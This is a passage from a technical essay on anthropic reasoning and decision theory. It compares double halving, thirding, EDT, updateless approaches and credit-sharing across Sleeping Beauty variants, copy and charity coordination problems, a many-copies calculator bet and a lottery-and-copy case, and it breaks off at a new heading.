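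Oesterheld was working on a different problem, how an agent can tell which objects in a physical description of the world are itself. Applied here, his proposal counts the blue awakening as Beauty. Seeing red then rules out no worlds, since each of the four contains an awakening that acts as she does. Conitzer's diagnosis is that double halving and EDT balance each other only if the awakenings that act alike are exactly the ones Beauty can't tell apart, and Oesterheld's proposal makes the two groups match again.

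It works less well when the link is strong but imperfect. If Beauty is 99% sure that she would do the same in a black room, a strict reading no longer lets her identify with her black-room self. She still expects that self to accept if she does, so she values Conitzer's bet at −2 + 6 × 0.99 = 3.94 and takes it. The reasoning may also become circular when the colour is evidence about the coin. If Beauty ignores the colour, she acts the same on red and blue, which seems to justify ignoring it, but if she responds to it, she acts differently, which seems to justify responding. A precise definition of "correlated" might avoid this, for example by covering any fixed relation between two choices, but then the agent needs another way to decide when to update on the colour.

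DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* uses Conitzer's case to defend updating on self-locating information. DiGiovanni argues that double halving doesn't reliably prevent Dutch books, so a follower of EDT who wants to avoid them has no special reason to prefer it. This is a fair objection to double halving as a complete theory of belief. It has less force against the narrow hybrid, which combines double halving with a restriction on which decisions the agent may treat as linked.

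### Conditioning on every detail

Real awakenings differ in their details even without coloured paper. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, turns this into a general method. Under full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), a person conditions on everything she remembers and perceives, including details that seem irrelevant, but only in the form "someone with exactly these memories and experiences exists". "Indexical" means self-locating. FNC is therefore the hybrid's way of updating, applied to an extremely detailed observation.

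Neal illustrates it with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely at first. Every subject tosses a coin three times in a separate room, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on some subject getting this sequence, the probability of there being 20 subjects rises from 5% to 6.9%. Neal thinks this is wrong, because you were bound to get some sequence, and because being recruited at all should favour larger numbers more strongly. Suppose you also condition on some subject having your age, hair colour, taste in music and opinion of rice pudding. Any one subject is so unlikely to fit this description that a match is almost exactly 20 times as likely with 20 subjects as with one. The probability of 20 subjects is then 9.5%, the same as if you reason from the fact that *you* were recruited.

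For Beauty, the detail might be a fly that crawls up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday. If the coin lands tails, her exact experience has two chances to occur instead of one, so Neal gives heads a probability of 1/3.

A little algebra connects this with double halving. Suppose some detail has an independent chance $q$ of occurring at each awakening. On heads, someone observes it with probability $q$, and on tails with probability $2q - q^2$. A double halver who observes it therefore gives tails a probability of

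$$\frac{2q - q^2}{q + 2q - q^2} = \frac{2-q}{3-q}.$$

Her credence in tails is ½ after seeing a detail that was certain to occur, 0.6 after one with an even chance, and close to 2/3 after a very unlikely one. A double halver who updates on enough detail about her surroundings therefore gives almost the same answer as a thirder.

The detail doesn't affect the narrow hybrid's bets on the coin, because the hybrid values a bet at $(x_H + 2x_T)/(3-q)$, which has the same sign for every $q$. An agent that updates on the detail and then picks one act for all awakenings values the bet at $(x_H + 2(2-q)x_T)/(3-q)$. To accept a bet that loses 20 on heads, this agent demands more than 10 per tails awakening if it has noticed nothing unusual, which is correct, but only slightly more than 5 if it has noticed a very unlikely detail.

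Neal supports the answer 1/3 by adding a Prince who sleeps in the same room and also loses his memory, but wakes on both days whatever the coin does. If he wakes to find Beauty awake too, he should give heads a probability of 1/3, because on heads there was only a ½ chance of finding her awake. Beauty has the same information, so Neal sees no reason for her to disagree. A double halver in the Prince's position would have to stay at ½, since he sees Beauty awake at least once on either result. But if he saw her asleep, he would become certain of heads. Looking at her could then raise his probability for heads but never lower it, which is an uncomfortable result for double halving.

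Another of Neal's stories involves no memory loss. A sailor visits a woman in each of two ports and lets a coin decide whether he will have one child or two. On tails he has a child with each woman, and on heads he has one child, with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he has never opened. You are his child and haven't seen the guidebook either. Your mother can reason that she had a 1/2 chance of having his child on heads but was certain to have one on tails, so heads has a probability of 1/3. She has learned a fact about the world, that the woman in this port had a child. You can use that fact too, although to you it may feel like finding out which child you are.

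FNC blurs the line between self-locating facts and facts about the world, which the hybrid relies on. "Today is one of my awakenings" is self-locating and seems to give no evidence about the coin. By describing her surroundings more fully, Beauty can usually replace it with "There is an awakening with this fly, this heartbeat and this cough", a world fact that favours tails by two to one. Neal notes that a halver could resist by supposing that each awakening has a unique "essence" and conditioning on that as well, but he finds such essences contrived. He also restricts his method to universes small enough that an exact duplicate of your memories is unlikely.

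Stuart Armstrong objects in *Anthropics* that FNC makes an agent's beliefs change in ways the agent can foresee. If a universe is equally likely to contain one copy of an agent or a thousand, FNC gives the thousand-copy universe a probability of ½ while the copies are still identical. Then each copy watches 20 random coin tosses. Any particular sequence is nearly a thousand times as likely to turn up somewhere in the thousand-copy universe, so the probability of that universe rises to about 0.999, whatever sequence a copy sees. If the copies later forget everything except the last toss, the probability falls to about 2/3. In *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, he adds that thirding also allows predictable shifts, and he faults the self-sampling assumption for letting decisions change the probability of past events.

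The formula for the narrow hybrid's bets shows that foreseeable shifts in belief needn't make those bets bad, but FNC causes the hybrid a different problem. If Beauty's observation includes the fly and the heartbeat, no other instance shares it. She then has a thirder's beliefs and plans for a single awakening, so in practice she is a causal thirder. She bets sensibly on the coin, but she can stay stuck with the policy of never pressing the button, and two copies with different flies on their walls will defect against each other in a prisoner's dilemma. Keeping the benefits of planning together requires deciding in advance how much detail counts as part of an observation.

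## Copies in green rooms and strangers chosen to decide

Beauty loses nothing by leaving the fly on the wall out of her observation. It is harder for a person to leave out her own name, and two well-known problems show how much can depend on whether she does. Eliezer Yudkowsky posed one about copies in 2009, and a commenter called Psy-Kosh replied with one about ordinary people. Ape in the coat (2023), in *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, argues that they are the same problem and must have the same answer, but the hybrid agent can give them different answers.

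### Twenty copies

In Yudkowsky's problem, you go to sleep and twenty copies of you wake up. If a coin landed heads, 18 are in green rooms and 2 are in red rooms. If it landed tails, the numbers are reversed. The "coin" is really a binary digit of pi that you have never looked up. The experimenter offers a deal to everyone in a green room. If they all say yes, he will pay $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red one. You care equally about all the copies.

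On heads, the deal brings the copies 18 − 6 = $12 in total. On tails, it costs them 54 − 2 = $52. Before the coin flip, a policy of saying yes therefore has an expected value of ½ × 12 − ½ × 52 = −$20.

Now suppose you wake in a green room. Thirding weights heads and tails by 18 to 2, so it gives heads a probability of 90%. The older kind of halver, who sees herself as a random draw from all the copies, also gets 90%, because there are twenty copies either way. If you expect the others in green rooms to answer as you do, saying yes now looks worth 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = +$5.60. So you accept the deal, even though before waking you would have paid to stop your copies from accepting it.

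Yudkowsky first suspected that the problem came from caring about a varying number of copies, but he found that it also arises for an agent that cares only about paperclips. Suppose a unanimous yes creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. The expected value of saying yes is −1 paperclip before the update and +0.6 after it. He concluded that agents that update on this kind of evidence will rewrite themselves to stop doing so.

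The hybrid agent does not need to rewrite itself here. "Someone wakes in a green room" is true whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the probability of heads stays at ½, the deal is still worth −$20, and the agent refuses it. The narrow and wide versions agree because the people in red rooms have nothing to decide.

The agent who updates counts the copies twice, as the thirder who follows EDT did with Beauty's awakenings. She raises her probability of heads because heads puts 18 copies in green rooms, and then she credits her own "yes" with everything those 18 copies achieve together.

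### Ten people and a charity

Psy-Kosh pointed out that this can happen without copying anyone. Twenty people could each draw a marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or the reverse, and the people with green marbles could then vote on the same deal.

*Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* restates this more simply. Ten people who care about the same charity sit in separate rooms. An organiser tosses a coin and randomly picks one "decider" if it lands heads or nine if it lands tails. He tells each person whether she is a decider but says nothing about the others. Each decider then answers "yea" or "nay".

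- If every decider says nay, the charity gets $700.
- If every decider says yea, it gets $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails.
- If they disagree, it gets nothing.

If the ten plan together beforehand, always saying yea is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 1,000 = $550, so they should all say nay. Then one of them, Ann, learns that she is a decider. The chance of this was 1/10 on heads and 9/10 on tails, so she now thinks tails is 90% likely. If the others will answer as she does, yea is worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910, which beats nay.

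The hybrid agent behaves differently here than in the green rooms. "Ann is a decider" is a fact about the world, so Ann conditions on it. If she also plans for like-minded strangers as she would for copies of herself, as the wide version does, she says yea. With the coloured paper, the wide version planned one act for red and another for blue, but here it has no reason to plan different answers for different people, because disagreement pays nothing.

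Under the narrow version, Ann holds the answer of another decider, Bob, fixed, because he has learned that *Bob* is a decider, which is a different observation from hers. If the others would all say nay, then yea is worth only $10 to her and nay is worth $700. If they would all say yea, then yea is worth $910 and nay is worth $70. She would therefore keep to a plan of nay, but she would also keep to a plan of yea, which is $150 worse on average.

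Serial numbers on the copies' wrists would remove the difference between the two problems. A copy who reads 7 and sees green walls would condition on "copy 7 is in a green room", which makes the probability of heads 90%. A wide hybrid agent would then accept the deal for an apparent gain of $5.60. Strangers already have such labels, so an agent that treats their decisions as linked has this problem without any added serial numbers.

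### What the $910 measures

Suppose the ten people play 1,000 times and always say yea. Ann is a decider in about 500 rounds, of which 450 follow tails, and in those 500 rounds the charity gets $910 on average. In the other 500, about 450 follow heads, and the charity averages 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $190. The overall average is $550. Each of the other nine people would also find an average of $910 for the rounds in which they were deciders. These averages are all correct, and they exceed $550 because each tails round has nine deciders and each heads round only one.

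A commenter on *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* shows that the 90% is a valid probability by having an outsider make the decision. The organiser hands each decider a rock, and the outsider opens one door before choosing. If the person behind it has a rock, he should say yes, which yields $910 on average. If she doesn't, he should say no and take the $700. This strategy yields $805 on average, more than he could get without looking.

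Now suppose a host knows where the rocks are and always opens a door with a rock behind it. The outsider learns nothing about the coin, and saying yes is worth $550 again.

Ann's position resembles both. The organiser might easily have passed her over, so for her the rock is real evidence. But if he had passed her over, nobody would have switched to nay, because Bob or someone else would have had a rock, reasoned as she did, and said yea. For the purpose of making the group's decision, her situation is therefore the same as the host's version.

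The proof that the narrow hybrid keeps to the advance plan relied on the premise that an agent's instruction for an observation makes no difference in worlds where nobody has that observation. This is false if Ann's answer is linked to Bob's. Her reasoning then affects what the charity gets in the rounds where Bob decides and she doesn't, and she drops those rounds when she updates.

### Sharing the credit

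One remedy is for Ann to keep the 90% but claim only part of the credit. If there are nine deciders, she counts a ninth of the donation as hers. Yea is then worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110, and nay is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140, so she refuses. In the green rooms, the same method values the deal at 0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = −$2.

These figures are the advance values divided by the expected number of deciders, which is 5 for the charity and 10 for the green rooms. Let $N_w$ be the number of deciders in world $w$, assume every world has at least one, and let $\bar N$ be the expected number. Then

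$$\sum_w \frac{P(w)\,N_w}{\bar N}\cdot\frac{U(w,\pi)}{N_w} \;=\; \frac{1}{\bar N}\sum_w P(w)\,U(w,\pi).$$

Updating multiplies each world's weight by its number of deciders, and sharing the credit divides by the same number.

Yudkowsky reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested this for the paperclip case. Yudkowsky's first reaction was "Ewwww". Armstrong took up the idea in 2012 in the technical report *Anthropics*. For identical copies, thirding with shared credit leads to the same choices as halving with full credit.

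For strangers, the two methods give different answers. In the discussion of *Anthropics*, a commenter asks whether they match only when the halver's reference class is exactly the group responsible for the decision, and Armstrong agrees that the class has to be suitable. Ann's class isn't suitable, and double halving with full credit gives her $910 for yea, while thirding with shared credit favors nay. Sharing credit also keeps Beauty from taking a losing bet in Conitzer's white room. If she halves her expected winnings of 18 because two awakenings earn them, she values the bet at ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2.

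On this evidence, sharing the credit does better than the hybrid design. But it is hard to say what the shares measure. If the other eight deciders will say yea on tails, Ann's nay would cost the charity the full $1,000, not a ninth of it. One commenter on the charity problem suggests changing the rules so that each decider receives an equal part of the money and passes it on. Ann's part is then worth $110 or $140 on average, but if she cares about the charity, she has no reason to count only the money she passes on herself.

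Refusing has a better justification if we change what happens when people disagree. Suppose that on tails each yea adds $33.33 to a basic $700, whatever the other deciders say, so that nine yeas still make $1,000. If Ann holds the others' answers fixed, her yea gains $33.33 with probability 0.9 and loses $600 with probability 0.1. Her expected loss is $30, exactly the gap between $110 and $140, and she can refuse without any theory of responsibility. But if she treats all the answers as linked, she still compares $910 with $700 and says yea.

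A commenter on *Anthropics* uses this kind of change against the linked updater in a two-person version. On heads, the organiser asks one person to guess the coin, and on tails he asks both. A correct answer pays 10, wrongly guessing tails pays 7, both wrongly guessing heads pays 8, and disagreement pays 0. Beforehand, the expected payoff is 9 for a policy of guessing heads and 8.5 for guessing tails. But a person who is asked puts tails at 2/3, and if she assumes that the other would make the same guess, she expects 9 from guessing tails and 8.67 from guessing heads.

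Now raise the payoff for disagreement from 0 to 9. On tails, each wrong guess then lowers the payoff by 1 whatever the other person does, so she can ignore the other person. She loses 1 with probability 2/3 if she guesses heads and 3 with probability 1/3 if she guesses tails, so she should guess heads. But a linked updater never uses the payoff for disagreement in her calculation, so she guesses tails under both rules. The commenter calls any method that does this suspect. This is a good test, but it doesn't prove that she is wrong under the original rules, where disagreement is disastrous.

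Sharing the credit also doesn't solve counterfactual mugging, where the agent's choice matters in a world in which nobody asks it anything. That world has no deciders, so updating multiplies its weight by zero, and no later division of credit can restore it.

### Denying that strangers are linked

Ann might instead question whether her answer tells her anything about Bob's. Let P be the probability that any other deciders all say yea if she does on tails, and Q the probability that they all say nay if she does. Then

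- yea is worth 10 + 900P
- nay is worth 70 + 630Q

With perfect links, P and Q are both 1 and the values are $910 and $700. With no link, P and Q are forecasts of what other people will do. If each of the other eight would independently say yea with some fixed probability, Ann should say yea when that probability is above about 71%.

So denying the link turns the problem into one of coordination. Ann should do what she expects the others to do, which isn't necessarily to refuse. This works well if the ten have met beforehand and agreed on nay, since anyone who breaks the agreement expects the charity to get $10 instead of $700. One commenter compares it to meeting a friend at a pizzeria. If you notice a better one two blocks away, you still go to the one you agreed on, because you care more about eating with your friend than about having better pizza.

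If they haven't met, Ann has to guess which answer the others will settle on. An obvious reason to expect nay is that it is the better policy when judged before the draw. But if she relies on that reason, she is using the advance plan, and the 90% plays no part in her choice between the two conventions.

The denial is also hard to believe about people who find the same arguments convincing. Another commenter says that if every decider will think of whatever argument persuades you, you might as well pretend that they are all copies. He suspects that problems of this kind are about how a decision procedure finds other procedures correlated with it, rather than about consciousness or existence. If he is right, the hybrid design should separate cases by whether the deciders decide alike, not by whether they can tell themselves apart. An agent that refuses to link its decisions with those of like-minded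 strangers also does worse in other problems, since it will defect against them in a prisoner's dilemma.

With Armstrong's self-confirming linkings, from the discussion of Beauty's values, the ten strangers could adopt the belief "we will all answer alike" and make it true. Ann must still choose between the coin's original probability, which favours nay, and the updated 90%, which favours yea. Armstrong describes his theory as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory, which suggests that its answer is nay.

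### A million strangers

Benja Fallenstein's *SUDT* (short for "simple updateless decision theory") presents a deliberately simple model of updateless choice and applies it to a far more lopsided version of Psy-Kosh's problem. A powerful being called Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin with a 1/1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, Omega asks all of them to choose between H and T. If it lands tails, Omega asks only one person, picked at random. If every answer matches the coin, humanity gets a very good future. Otherwise, Omega destroys the world.

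A policy of choosing T saves the world 99.9% of the time. But when Omega asks someone, she knows that she was certain to be asked if the coin landed heads and had a one-in-a-million chance if it landed tails. She updates to odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads, and if she expects everyone else to reason as she does, she chooses H. If everyone reasons this way, the world survives one time in a thousand.

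Fallenstein also gives a version with a million copies. On heads they all wake in green rooms, and on tails one wakes in a green room and the rest in red. The table shows each method's results on all four problems. The hybrid method treats the deciders' answers as linked.

| Problem | Policy as judged beforehand | After updating on being a decider | What the hybrid does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 copies, accept the deal | −$20 | +$5.60 | Refuses |
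| 10 strangers, say yea (nay gives $700) | $550 | $910 | Says yea |
| A million copies, choose H | 0.1% chance of survival | 99.9% | Chooses T |
| A million strangers, choose H | 0.1% chance of survival | 99.9% | Chooses H |

Fallenstein calls the version with strangers the "probably counterfactual mugging". In counterfactual mugging, an agent acts for the sake of a world that its observations have ruled out. In the version with strangers, it acts for the sake of a large set of worlds. Its observations have ruled out most of them, so the rest have a very low total probability.

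The updater's case for H assumes that the other people choose as she does, and the argument for T uses that assumption against her. Suppose the coin landed tails and Omega asked somebody else. The version of her who would have been asked exists in that world only as an abstract piece of reasoning that nobody carries out, which Fallenstein calls an "l-zombie", short for "logical zombie". But the person Omega did ask goes through the same reasoning and reaches the same conclusion. If links between minds are strong enough to justify H when a million people are deciding, they also connect her choice to what happens in the worlds she was about to discard.

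This is a strong reply to someone who links everybody's decisions and then updates. She can still avoid it by giving up the links, with the consequences described above, or by saying that she doesn't care what happens in worlds she knows aren't actual. A commenter on *SUDT* defends a similar view, that a decider may give no weight to outcomes in worlds she doesn't inhabit. Fallenstein accepts that someone with those values should choose H, because a decision theory has to take an agent's values as given.

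But Fallenstein doesn't share those values, and doesn't completely stop caring when imagining being an l-zombie who could still influence the real world. The translation of updating into values also fails when a decision affects whether the decider exists, because the result then depends on the value she assigns to worlds without her, which ordinary updating doesn't use. Ann would also need peculiar values, since even before the draw she would have to be indifferent to what the charity receives in any round where the organiser doesn't choose her.

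### Accepting the higher figure

A defender of updating can say yea. DiGiovanni's defence of Beauty's second bet, in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, also applies to the charity. If the ten can bind themselves before the draw, they should bind themselves to nay. But if Ann finds herself a decider and has made no commitment, she should say yea, because the rounds in which the organiser passed her over aren't happening.

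The position is consistent and, unlike the hybrid, treats copies and strangers alike. But it costs the charity $150 a round whenever the group has had no chance to commit. Before the draw, each of the ten would want to pay up to that much on the charity's behalf for a device that made them all say nay. In the million-person version, the position leads to almost certain extinction. If Omega ran it a thousand times, a million people would choose H and be right in about one run. In the other 999, a single person would choose H, confident that she wasn't alone, and be wrong. Almost every run would therefore end in extinction, even though almost everyone who decided, counted across all the runs, was right.

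A defender of the hybrid might try to save it by changing what counts as Ann's observation. One commenter on the charity problem says that the real decision-maker is the "collective of the deciders", which may have one member or nine. This collective always learns that it will decide, so it learns nothing about the coin. In the hybrid's terms, Ann should condition on "someone is a decider" and leave out the name. Her probability for the coin then stays at ½, she values yea at $550, and she says nay to the charity for the same reason that an agent using the hybrid refuses the deal in the green rooms.

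This requires Ann to disregard a fact she knows about the world, just as Beauty had to disregard "someone sees red". The rule also can't be that names never matter, because the outsider who opens Ann's door needs to know whether *Ann* has a rock. If he conditioned only on "someone has a rock", he would always say no and give up $105 a round. He and Ann learn the same fact about the same person, but he should use it because nobody else decides in the rounds where her hands are empty.

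## A calculator's answer in a universe with many copies

Ann's 90% misled her because the organiser picked nine times as many deciders on tails as on heads. Ordinary evidence can have the same effect without an organiser, since a good instrument shows more people the right answer than the wrong one. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* quotes a case that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, built around this effect.

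An agent can bet on a mathematical statement X that it hasn't worked out and considers 50% likely. X might be that some square number leaves a remainder of 139,926 when divided by 314,159. (This is true, though proving it takes some number theory.) The agent has a calculator that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, at random, and its answer is that X is true. Christiano thinks the agent should now bet as though X were 99% likely, which means risking at most $99 to win $1.

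Suppose the bet pays $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false. An agent with no copies values it at 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −$9.01 and refuses. Now suppose the universe is so big that it contains N copies of the agent, each with its own calculator and the same offer. The agent cares about the total money the copies make, and it expects every copy whose calculator says "true" to choose as it does. The bet is about mathematics so that X is true for all the copies or for none, whereas a coin could land differently in different places.

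### Counting the right answers twice

An agent that updates first puts X at 99%. Then it counts the copies that will act with it. If X is true, about 0.99N copies saw "true", and each of them wins $1. If X is false, only about 0.01N saw "true", but each of them loses $1,000. In dollars, accepting is worth

$$0.99 \times 0.99N \;-\; 0.01 \times 0.01N \times 1{,}000 \;\approx\; +0.88N,$$

so the agent accepts. It would go as far as odds of 9,801 to 1, like somebody who thought X was 99.99% likely. If it counts copies but leaves X at its original 50%, accepting is worth

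$$0.5 \times 0.99N \;-\; 0.5 \times 0.01N \times 1{,}000 \;\approx\; -4.5N,$$

and the break-even odds are 99 to 1, as Christiano thinks they should be.

The first sum uses the calculator's accuracy twice, once to raise the probability of X and once to count the winners. The thirder who follows EDT likewise uses the number of Beauty's awakenings twice, but the coin changes that number. In the calculator case, every world has N copies, and only the share that saw "true" varies.

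The size of the error depends on N. Strictly, the agent knows its own calculator's answer and has to estimate only the other N − 1, so the value of accepting is 0.88N − 9.89. This is −9.01 for a single copy and stays negative up to eleven copies, but with twelve it is positive and the agent takes the bet. The error also occurs only if the calculators fail independently. If they all ran the same faulty program, all N copies would see "true" whether the program was right or wrong, and the updater would bet at 99 to 1. An updater that cared only about its own winnings would also bet at those odds.

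A learning algorithm could pick up the same habit without any theory of belief. Suppose N identical copies play many rounds. In each round, a coin determines whether the copies that saw "true" or the copies that saw "false" may bet on their calculators' answer, and each copy that bets is rewarded with the whole group's winnings. In half the rounds, the chosen group is right, and 0.99N copies receive 0.99N each. In the other half, it is wrong, and 0.01N copies receive −10N each. The average reward per bet is +0.88N, so the copies learn to bet, although together they lose an average of 4.5N a round. If each copy received only its own winnings, the average would be −9.01 and they would learn to refuse.

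Christiano concludes that principles such as simplicity can help set an EDT agent's starting probabilities, but that the agent should not update them on its observations. DiGiovanni, who defends updating in general, sees no principled reason to apply standards of good reasoning to priors but not to the rules for changing them.

### The objection that more people win

*Lukas Finnveden's Shortform* calls mistakes of this kind "accounting errors". Some people who replied don't think there is a mistake. If X is true, 99 times as many copies win as would lose if X were false, and an agent that cares about all of them seems right to take this into account.

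The 99% trust in the calculator already accounts for the fact that more copies win when X is true. Suppose there are a thousand different statements, half of them true, with N copies facing each. Of the 500N copies that see "true" and accept, 99% are right, and no group of bettors here is right 99.99% of the time. The 495N winners make $495N in total, and the other 5N copies lose $5,000N.

A sharper form of the objection is that the updating agent reaches its favourable figure by ignoring the copies that lose in the world it considers likely, where X is true. Those copies saw "false", and the same reasoning leads them to bet that X is false, at the same ruinous odds. Leaving them out seems right because they don't take the agent's own bet. But if the agent includes them, the copies' total comes to 0.99N − 0.01N × 1,000 = −9.01N whether X is true or false, so the agent can refuse to bet without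 any opinion about X.

One reply to Finnveden offers an analogy in which a single agent looks at the calculator and may then be cloned N times. The chance of cloning is 99% if the calculator was right and 1% if it was wrong. When N is large, the agent should bet at about 9,801 to 1, and the reply argues that Christiano's agent should too. But planning in advance also gives odds of 9,801 to 1 in the cloning story, because the calculator's answer and the cloning are separate chance events that each favour the winners by 99 to 1. Christiano's universe has only one such factor, the accuracy of the calculators, and a plan made in advance counts it once.

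### One copy, a hundred copies and very many

The narrow version of the hybrid does update, but only on the fact that at least one copy saw "true". It then counts how many copies it expects to have seen "true", given that at least one did. Multiplying the two ratios gives its break-even odds:

$$\frac{1-0.01^N}{1-0.99^N}\;\times\;\frac{0.99N\,/\,(1-0.01^N)}{0.01N\,/\,(1-0.99^N)}\;=\;99.$$

If there is only one copy, "at least one copy saw 'true'" means the same as "my calculator said 'true'". Updating on that fact therefore fully accounts for the calculator's answer, since there are no other copies to count.

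With a hundred copies, at least one is practically certain to see "true" if X is true. If X is false, there is still a 63.4% chance that at least one of the hundred calculators shows "true", so learning that someone saw "true" favours X by only 1.58 to 1. After this update, the agent expects 99 copies to have seen "true" if X is true and only 1.58 if X is false, a ratio of 62.8 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios gives 99 again.

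| Copies | Probability of X after the update | Odds from the update | Ratio of expected copies | Break-even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99 | 1 | 99 |
| 10 | 91.3% | 10.5 | 9.47 | 99 |
| 100 | 61.2% | 1.58 | 62.8 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 50.001% | 1.00004 | 99.0 | 99 |
| Very many | 50% | 1 | 99 | 99 |

The narrow hybrid refuses the $1,000 bet however many copies (N) there are, because the probability that somebody saw "true" divides one ratio and multiplies the other. It values the bet at −$9.01 with one copy, about −$551 with a hundred, and about −$4.5N with very many.

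The narrow hybrid would make the same choice here if it skipped the update and kept the prior, so it is unclear why it should update. Finnveden raises this objection to Christiano's suggestion that an EDT agent might exclude only the worlds in which its decision has no effects, saying that such an update "doesn't serve any decision-relevant purpose".

### When every observation is made somewhere

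In the bottom row of the table, the calculator's answer rules out no worlds. Somebody sees "true" and somebody sees "false" whatever the facts about X, so the agent learns only which of these people it is. The same goes for a thermometer reading, because in a large enough universe some copy in a freezing room has a broken thermometer that shows 20 degrees. These observations are evidence only about the agent's place in the world, so the hybrid does not update on them.

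In the notation of the first section, $E_o$ now has probability one for every observation, so $P(w\mid E_o)$ equals $P(w)$. The wide version's formula is then the same as the fully updateless agent's. The narrow version also judges its options by the prior, though still for one observation at a time. The agent's design hasn't changed, but every observation now counts only as information about which copy it is, so it has no facts about the world to update on.

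This can improve the agent's choices. Suppose many copies of Psy-Kosh's charity experiment exist across the universe. They all use the same digit of pi as the coin, so it lands the same way in every copy, but each copy draws its deciders at random separately. Some copy of Ann is a decider whichever way the coin landed, so the wide version leaves the probability of tails at 50%, values yea at $550 a round instead of $910, and chooses nay. The coloured light stops misleading it for the same reason.

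A narrow hybrid, which cares only about its own money, whichever copy it is, does much worse. It gains $1 or loses $1,000 however many others saw "true", so counting copies no longer makes up for the evidence that the update left out. In a very large universe, it would refuse to risk more than $1 to win $1 on X, even after a 99% reliable calculator showed "true". The wide version avoids this by averaging over all the copies it might have been before any of them saw an answer. If X is true, 99% of them win, and if X is false, 1% of them lose. The two cases are equally likely, so the odds are again 99 to 1.

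Cosmologists face a version of this problem. According to *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (Bostrom 2002), current theories describe a world so big that all possible observations are made somewhere, so it is unclear what could count as evidence against them. Bostrom's answer appeals to observation selection effects, the ways in which what we see depends on someone being in a position to see it. *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (2017) develops a Bayesian framework in which evidence about the here and now can bear on hypotheses about the whole world, even one with an infinite population. A double halver can't use either remedy as it stands, because she gives no weight to how common her observation is.

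Infinite space is one source of copies, and quantum theory may be another. On the many-worlds (Everett) interpretation, every possible result of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the world. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (Wallace, 2026) argues that the theory implies this when physicists apply it to large objects as well as small ones, and that no rival accounts for all the experimental results. Wallace writes that quantum processes keep splitting the world into "unfathomably many copies of itself". If the calculator's errors come from quantum events, each answer appears in some branch every time anybody uses it. The agent can replace the number of copies with the weights that quantum theory assigns to the branches, 0.99 and 0.01, and the sums come out the same as before.

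Wallace admits that his claim is controversial. One alternative treats the quantum state as a guide to what an experimenter should expect, not as a description of anything that exists between measurements. Wallace considers this radically incomplete because it can't explain why a piece of laboratory equipment measures one thing and not another. But if each measurement has a single result and the universe is too small to contain duplicates, the calculator's answer still gives information about X, and the hybrid keeps both its planning rule and its updating rule.

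Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, raises a different doubt, about what could justify any particular degree of confidence about which of several identical observers one is. When someone wakes at an unknown hour, a biological process has determined when she woke, and her confidence about the time can reflect how that process works. No comparable process puts a person into one copy or another. Adlam concludes that these probabilities only have to be consistent, and that this may undermine some reasoning about multiverses. In betting, she argues, they only reflect the bettor's goals. This fits the calculator case quite well. An agent that adds up everyone's money gets 99 to 1 without considering how likely its own calculator is to be one of the good ones, while the selfish narrow agent has the same evidence and gets even odds.

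The hybrid is unstable even if the agent starts out thinking a vast universe unlikely. Suppose the agent gives one chance in a million to a universe in which every observation is made, and otherwise believes that it has no copies. Every possible sequence of coin tosses occurs somewhere in the vast universe, so the shift that Armstrong noticed in full non-indexical conditioning happens here too. After watching 20 tosses, the agent considers the two universes about equally likely, and after 40 it favours the vast one by a million to one. Unless it starts with a probability of exactly zero for such a universe, or ignores most of what it sees, it will soon become convinced that it has hardly anything to update on.

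### Buying a ticket and making copies

Finnveden's "buy and copy" case shows what can happen when an agent influences how many copies it has. A lottery ticket costs $10 and has a 1% chance of winning $100. The agent cares only about how much money a certain charity receives, and it can cheaply make up to 1,000 copies of itself in any state of mind. It considers a plan to buy a ticket and, if it wins, give the $100 to the charity and then make 1,000 copies that believe they are still considering the plan. If it loses, it will do nothing more.

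An agent that uses thirding and EDT compares how often it should expect to find itself considering the plan after a win and after a loss. With a win there are 1,001 such occasions, and with a loss there is one. Its probability of a win, given that it adopts the plan, is

$$\frac{0.01\times 1{,}001}{0.01\times 1{,}001+0.99\times 1}=\frac{10.01}{11}=0.91.$$

The ticket therefore seems worth $91 to the charity, so the agent prefers it to donating the $10. If it did this a thousand times, it would spend $10,000 and the charity would get about $1,000. Even so, 91% of the instances that considered the plan would be right in thinking they had won.

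One reply to Finnveden blames EDT, which in such cases "manages the news", meaning that it chooses an act because it would be a good sign and not because it would cause anything good. Another participant asks whether EDT ever does this without thirding. Replacing either EDT or thirding is enough to prevent the purchase. A causal thirder who expects to adopt the plan thinks there is a 1/11 chance that she is the original. If she is, the ticket costs the charity $10 and brings it $1 on average. If she is a copy, her choice changes nothing. She therefore refuses. A double halver who follows EDT also refuses, because somebody considers the plan whether the ticket wins or loses, so the chance of winning stays at 1% and the ticket is still worth $1.

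A double halver who links her choices across different observations goes wrong in a variation where the agent sees a random three-digit number, from 000 to 999, while it considers the plan. The 1,000 copies it makes after a win each see a different number. Suppose the agent sees 417. Someone was certain to see 417 after a win, but the chance was one in a thousand after a loss. If the agent expects to adopt the plan whatever number it sees, it again puts the chance of a win at 91%. The narrow hybrid changes only its instruction for 417 and still refuses. In a universe so large that somebody sees 417 whether the agent wins or loses, the wide version also refuses. Thirding gives $91 there too, because it counts how many instances see 417.

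### Updating on a proof

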